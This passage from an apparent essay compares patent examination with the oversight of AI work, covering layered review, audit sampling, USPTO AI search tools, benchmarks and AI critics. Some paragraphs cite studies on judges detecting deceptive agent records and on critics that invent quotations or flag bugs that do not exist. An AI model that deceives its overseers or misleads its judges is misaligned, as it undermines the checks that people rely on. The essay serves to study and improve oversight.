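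Later experiments support the general pattern but show that the role of ability is more complicated. *FormalJudge* (2026) used four sizes of the same model as both judge and overseen agent and tested all 16 pairings, with 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each agent size. AI judges became less accurate as the agent got larger, and small judges did worst. A method based on formal verification held up better, and its lead grew with agent size.

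*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a checker does not always have to be stronger than the model it checks. On one broad test of knowledge, a same-sized model from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger model. On an open-ended trivia test, stronger checkers did better, presumably because they knew facts that the first model didn't. A developer choosing a second layer should consider whether the first model is more likely to fail from ignorance or from a blind spot.

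### When another layer is worth adding

Three layers of review that each catch 80 percent of flaws would together miss fewer than 1 percent if their mistakes were independent. But if one flaw in ten is of a kind that no layer can detect, just over 10 percent get through. Adding a fourth or fifth layer of the same kind would hardly reduce that share, but adding one reviewer who uses a different method might.

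The upper layer should check a random sample that includes work the lower layer accepted. It also has to adjust what it finds for the share of work it didn't check. If a developer audits 5 percent of an AI system's outputs during training and penalizes each flaw found, the system receives, on average, only a twentieth of the penalty it would get if every output were checked. Multiplying each penalty by 20 corrects the average but makes training noisier. The patent office doesn't make this kind of correction when it calculates its error rate, so eight errors in eight reviews become a rate of 5.7 percent.

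Upper reviewers need time too. Short reviews are better for catching flaws, while long ones are better for finding out how well the lower layer works. Suppose 10 percent of outputs are flawed, a reviewer has 1,000 hours and the search model's usual rate applies. Spending one hour on each of 1,000 outputs finds about ten flaws, while spending ten hours on each of 100 finds only about six. But the estimated flaw rate would be about 1 percent from the short reviews and 6 percent from the long ones, which is much closer to the true rate.

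Bodkin and colleagues propose an upper layer of review for AI research. Independent auditors would select an important piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, that work would stop until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything, whereas a patent examiner can fail every review without consequences.

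The audits would test whether people understand the work, but people can understand a design and still overlook its flaw. The audits would also cover only a small part of what AI systems produce, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Choosing the most important work makes sense for preventing harm, but the auditors would need to pick some of the rest at random to estimate how much of it nobody understands.

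## AI tools for the reviewer

A reviewer who can't get more time or colleagues may still get better tools. The US patent office has given examiners AI search since 2022, and it now wants AI to summarize applications, compare claims with earlier documents and help write decisions. Examiners have used the search tools more than two million times. But when GAO looked in 2025, the office had not checked whether the tools helped examiners find better prior art.

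### From similarity search to agents

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the examiner must still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity Search (2022) | The application's text and classification, and any passages the examiner selects | Similar US and foreign patent documents | Whether a document shows the claimed features, and what exists outside patents |
| Automated search pilot (2025) | Classification, specification, claims and abstract | Up to ten ranked patent documents, before examination starts | The same, plus whatever the list missed |
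| Generative tools and agents (planned) | The application and the prior art | Summaries, comparisons of claims with documents, draft reasoning | Every quotation, date and legal conclusion |

Similarity Search looks for patent documents that resemble the application, so the examiner does not have to think of every keyword. According to USPTO's *New Artificial Intelligence Functionality in PE2E Search* (2022), the examiner can narrow the search by technology or by selecting passages of text, and the system records each search in the application's file. A related feature called "More Like This" starts from a document the examiner has already found. An assistant commissioner's memo, Hanlon's *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (2025), changed the examiners' manual to require a Similarity Search on ordinary (utility) and plant applications.

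Searching for similar text works better for assessing novelty than obviousness. A single document that shows the whole invention will usually resemble the application, but a document that supplies one missing feature may not. In the hose clamp case, the second document concerned fasteners for clothing, and a search for text similar to the application would probably have ranked it very low.

The 2025 pilot moved the search to before the examiner opened the case. Under USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), the office sent the applicant a ranked list of the documents found and put a copy in the file. The applicant could ignore it, narrow the claims, postpone examination, or drop the application and recover some fees. The examiner had to consider the listed documents like any others in the office's search files, but had to cite one only if a rejection relied on it. According to USPTO's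 *Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program*, an examiner who handles a later continuation will not necessarily consider documents that appeared only on the list.

Few applicants asked for the list. The office had room for 3,200 applications, but by April 16, 2026 it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026). The office had waived the $450 fee in March, and it extended the deadline to June 1, but the pilot has since closed. The fee was small compared with the cost of an application, so it probably wasn't the main obstacle. An applicant who would rather not know about prior art has little reason to pay for a list of it and have the office put a copy in the examiner's file.

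The results may also have been poor. One attorney told IPWatchdog that three of the ten documents on a client's list were "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven were useless for rejecting the application. This is a single complaint, and a truly new invention would also produce a list of poor matches.

The patent office has adopted generative AI, which writes text, more slowly. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of an office webinar, reports that in April 2026 examiners were not yet allowed to use it for official examination. Supervisors had been testing an approved tool since the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. The office planned small pilots in which AI would outline what the claims mean, summarize the invention and match each part of a claim to a passage in the prior art. Later tools might also propose combinations of documents and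 draft the reasons for calling them obvious. Every suggestion would have to be traceable to a source, and the examiner would remain the author of the decision.

Will (2026) reported in *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* that by September an AI tool had summarized more than 100,000 applications for examiners, and that the office's language model, Scout, had more than 7,000 users. Summaries save reading time but tend to leave out minor features from deep in the specification, and applicants often rescue a rejected claim by adding such a feature.

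Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said in October that AI agents could cut the time an application spends in review to a year, because examiners could talk things over by phone (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). The office's rules limit those calls, since a second interview needs a supervisor's approval (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026). If the agents follow the April plans, they will use the application and the prior art to produce comparisons and draft reasoning. The examiner will have to check that each quoted passage exists, that it predates the application and that a technician would have had a reason to combine it with the others.

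### Heavy use, little evidence

Examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with the AI search features by September 2023. Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025) quotes an official as saying that examiners used one AI search tool almost 850,000 times between March 2024 and February 2025. That is about 95 uses per examiner, or two for each application completed in a year. Neither total shows whether a search changed a decision. The manual now requires Similarity Search, so usage counts mostly measure compliance.

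In an office survey from fiscal year 2024, 46 percent of examiners said they were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with their prior art search tools. This figure covers all search tools, not only AI tools, and examiners in GAO's focus groups complained mainly about crashes and buttons that stopped working. In the 2023 surveys, examiners reported that the available AI tools made examination take longer and were not yet useful.

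A search tool can easily make examination longer. If it suggests ten documents and the examiner spends five minutes on each, the list takes 50 minutes. In the simple search model, if an application is invalid and the examiner has not yet found the flaw, 50 minutes of ordinary searching has about an 8 percent chance of finding it. If reading the suggested documents has a lower chance, the time is better spent on ordinary searching.

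For *Bureaucratic Backchannel* (2025), Bateyko, Gosciak and colleagues collected 4,034 discussion threads from a Reddit forum for patent examiners, used a language model to pick out those about AI, and read the 134 that remained after a human check. Examiners described the similarity tools as unreliable, and some said they rarely used them. Before the office banned outside chatbots, some examiners had tried them for finding prior art and got misleading or invented results, while others found them useful for writing search queries. Many of the tools examiners asked for were for clerical work, such as transcribing calls and formatting drafts.

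People who complain online may not be typical, and some forum members may never have worked at the office. Bateyko and colleagues also point out that their study shows what examiners say, not what they do. Still, the complaints match the office's own surveys, which use representative samples. Both sources predate the newest tools, so they are weak evidence about the tools examiners have now.

GAO noted in November 2026 that the office had since expanded AI search while raising output requirements and cutting training. Because these changes overlap, the effect of the tools is hard to isolate, and the office can blame the workload for any drop in quality while crediting AI for any reduction in the backlog.

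The office has promised not to expand its generative tools without clear evidence of better quality. According to Snell & Wilmer, the office will look at time saved on routine work, the clarity of first office actions, changes in the number of late amendments and requests for continued examination, and examiners' satisfaction. Most of these could improve while decisions got worse. An examiner who allowed more bad applications would save time and receive fewer requests for continued examination, because applicants who get their patents have no rejection to fight.

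The office could run a better test with patents that its judges have cancelled. When they cancel a patent, the judges nearly always rely on at least one document that the examiner did not have. The office could give a search tool each patent's original application and count how often that document appears among the first ten results. It would have to use recent cases, because the tool's training data includes the documents that earlier patents cite. The test would cover only documents in the tool's databases, and it would not show whether a busy examiner would recognize the right document on the list.

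### When the applicant chooses the words

Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine learning and human capital complementarities*, tested how people search for prior art with a machine-learning tool. They randomly assigned participants, who played the part of patent examiners, to use either the tool or conventional keyword search, and gave some of them expert guidance about the technology.

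The experiment focused on a weakness in the tool's input. The tool searches with text written by applicants, who can leave out or disguise the words that would lead to documents damaging to their application. Choudhury and colleagues found that the tool favored documents whose wording resembled the claims. People needed knowledge of the field to get from those documents to the most relevant prior art.

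In the vehicle example from the patent office's training course, an applicant could call a heated steering wheel an "annular directional control with a resistive thermal layer". A tool that matches wording might return documents about resistive layers, but someone who knows cars would understand the phrase and search for heated steering wheels.

Choudhury and colleagues found that "vintage-specific" skill, which belongs to one generation of technology, also mattered. People with the right technical background got more out of the machine-learning tool. When an office introduces a new tool, its best searchers with the old one may therefore not be the best with the new one, at least at first.

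Language models are much better than they were in 2020 and would probably not be misled by the steering wheel phrase, but they cannot recover information that the application leaves out. If the applicant never mentions that the same mechanism is common in ovens, the model has to make that connection from general knowledge, and the examiner has to recognize that it matters. The examiner's expertise is therefore still useful, but the office has cut the training that provides it.

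The same problem arises when a reviewer's search tool relies on an AI system's description of its own work. A code change labeled "minor cleanup" could lead the tool to retrieve the wrong tests and past bugs. A developer can reduce this risk by having the tool search using the changed code instead of the description.

### Finding evidence and judging it

PANORAMA, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well language models perform separate steps of an examiner's job. It contains 8,143 US examination records, with the original applications, the documents examiners cited, and the examiners' rejections and allowances. Models must pick out the relevant prior art, find the paragraphs that matter, and decide whether a claim is new and nonobvious. They were fairly good at the first two steps but struggled with the third.

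This fits the order of the office's pilots, which start with summaries and matching claims to passages, and leave drafting obviousness arguments for later. But the results come from 2025 models. Today's models are much stronger, so the gap may have narrowed.

The benchmark also treats the examiner's decision as the correct answer, even though hurried examiners grant some patents they should refuse. Better models will not fix this problem. If examiners decided 85 percent of cases correctly, a model that always reached the right decision would score 85 percent, while one that copied every examiner's decision, including the mistakes, would score 100. High scores on such records would show that a model can replace an examiner, but not that it can correct an examiner's mistakes.

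In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton ran a comparable test of judgement in AI safety research. Models chose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

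With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60 percent is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have been close to guessing. Picking the best of several models also favors a lucky one. If five models all guessed at random, the chance that at least one would reach 60 percent is about 17 percent. A score slightly below 50 percent may likewise be bad luck. The human figure is easier to distinguish from chance, although experts' choices are only a rough guide to which research will turn out well.

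An assistant at this level could make a human reviewer less accurate. Suppose the reviewer is right 77 percent of the time, the model is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the reviewer is still right 69 percent of the time. If the reviewer adopted the model's verdict in half of the disagreements, the reviewer's accuracy would fall from 77 to 68.5 percent. The model might still help by turning up a fact the reviewer can check, but the reviewer should give its verdict very little weight.

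### AI critics, false alarms and over-reliance

An AI critic can point to a possible flaw and leave the reviewer to check it and make the decision. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also seemed able to detect flaws that they did not mention.

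Two years later, OpenAI researchers built CriticGPT to find bugs in code. They trained it on programs in which contractors had inserted and described subtle bugs. McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that people preferred its critiques to human ones for 63 percent of naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

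When an AI critic reports flaws that don't exist, it uses up the reviewer's time, which it is meant to save. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are flawed, and the critic flags 5 of those and 18 of the 90 good ones. The reviewer gets 23 warnings, and at ten minutes each, the 18 false ones take three hours. After enough false warnings, a reviewer may start dismissing warnings without reading them properly.

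Reviewers can also trust a critic too much. If the reviewer would have caught 6 of the 10 flaws alone and keeps looking just as carefully, the two together catch 8, assuming their misses are independent. If the reviewer looks only where the critic has raised a warning, they catch at most the 5 flaws it flagged. That is fewer than they would have caught alone, even though each correct warning was useful.

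Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this problem with people checking factual statements written by AI. An AI assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Showing only search results and evidence helped them judge better when to trust it. Combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence also worked better than using either alone.

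For patent examination, this suggests showing the examiner the passage that might defeat a claim, without a draft conclusion that the claim is obvious. The office's requirement that every AI suggestion be traceable to a source moves toward this. But the office's longer-term plan to have AI draft the argument as well would bring back the risk Jain and colleagues found. An examiner with 2.5 hours for a final rejection will be tempted to sign a fluent draft.

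Some AI judges in Kenton's and Elasky's debate experiments failed in similar ways. They accepted a critic's invented quotations or repeated the critic's view instead of checking the answer. These results may not carry over fully to people, but a person in a hurry has the same reasons to skip that check.

A developer can measure whether reviewers rely too much on an AI critic. It can put outputs with known flaws into ordinary work, remove the critic's warnings from half of them, and count how many of those unmarked flaws reviewers catch. If they catch far fewer than they did before they had the critic, they are relying on it instead of looking for themselves. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the critique would help prevent this. That takes time, so it may be practical only for important outputs and a random sample of the rest.

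### What happens to the saved hours

A tool that saves time improves decisions only if the reviewer gets to keep some of the time saved. The table uses the earlier search model, with 1,000 applications, of which 400 are invalid, and 20 hours per application. If the quota rises by 25 percent, the examiner has 16 hours per application. The second column shows how many hours of the old kind of work the examiner can still do on each one.

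| What happens | Equivalent hours | Invalid patents granted | Invalid share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 54 | 8% |
| Tool saves 4 hours, examiner keeps them | 24 | 36 | 6% |
| Tool saves 4 hours, quota rises 25 percent | 20 | 54 | 8% |
| Tool saves 2 hours, quota rises 25 percent | 18 | 66 | 10% |
| Tool costs 1 hour, quota rises 25 percent | 15 | 89 | 13% |

If examiners keep the four hours saved, the office grants a third fewer invalid patents. If the office raises the quota to use all four hours, quality stays the same but examiners finish more applications, which helps when hundreds of thousands are waiting. The last two rows show that decisions can get worse, even with a tool that saves a little time, if managers expect it to save a lot and raise the quota before measuring the saving.

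The patent office seems to have raised its quota before checking whether AI search saved time. The higher quota took effect in October 2025, the same month the search pilot began and Hanlon issued the memo on Similarity Search, and the office had no measurement showing a time saving. The increase was much smaller than the one in the table, but the tools would still have to save about one hour in 20 to keep decisions as good as before.

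The effect of AI tools on examination quality also depends on how examiners use the time they save. The promotion studies found that hurried examiners cut back on obviousness rejections, which take the most work. An office that wanted better decisions could reserve the time saved on summaries and formatting for finding documents to combine, or for a second search after an applicant rewrites the claims. Under the present system, examiners would earn no extra credit for doing either, so most would probably use the time to finish another application.

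AI developers face the same choice when an AI critic speeds up code review. They could hold the number of reviews per person steady for a few months and measure how many known flaws reviewers catch with and without the tool before deciding how much of the saved time to use for more reviews.

### Applicants with the same tools

Applicants are also using AI. At a conference reported in Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patent applications drafted by AI. The speakers' companies sell or develop AI, and attorneys may admire a draft that doesn't describe a patentable invention. But if the speakers are right, examiners will be even less able to judge from good writing how much care went into an application.

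Cheaper drafting could also increase the number of applications. If a tool cuts the time for each examination by a share s, the same staff can handle this much growth in filings before the saving is gone:

s / (1 − s)

A tool that saves examiners 20 percent of their time can let them handle 25 percent more applications. At the 2024 level of about 527,000 new applications, that is roughly 132,000 more a year. Filings have not surged so far, and early in 2026 examiners were issuing first decisions faster than new applications arrived. Filing fees and the lawyers' time each application takes still limit the number of filings, although AI is likely to reduce that time.

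Better tools for applicants could make examination easier. An applicant who finds the closest prior art before filing can write narrower claims, which examiners grant more often and finish sooner. That was the aim of the 2025 pilot. The same search can also help an applicant keep that prior art from being found. With an AI drafting tool and a similarity search, an applicant could write 50 versions of a specification and file the one for which the search ranks the most damaging document lowest. The duty of candor would require the applicant to disclose that document, but the applicant could put it on a long list that the examiner has no time to read.

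Even honest use of AI search by applicants can reduce how many flaws an examiner's tool finds. Suppose 100 applications each have a flaw, and AI search can find 70 of the flaws. If only examiners have the tool, it exposes 70. If applicants run a similar search first and fix or drop those 70 applications, the examiner's tool finds almost nothing, although the system as a whole works better. The remaining 30 flaws are the ones that AI search misses, perhaps because the evidence is an old product or a common practice that nobody wrote down. It would then make sense for examiners to keep the tool despite its low hit rate, and to spend their own hours on kinds of evidence it does not cover.
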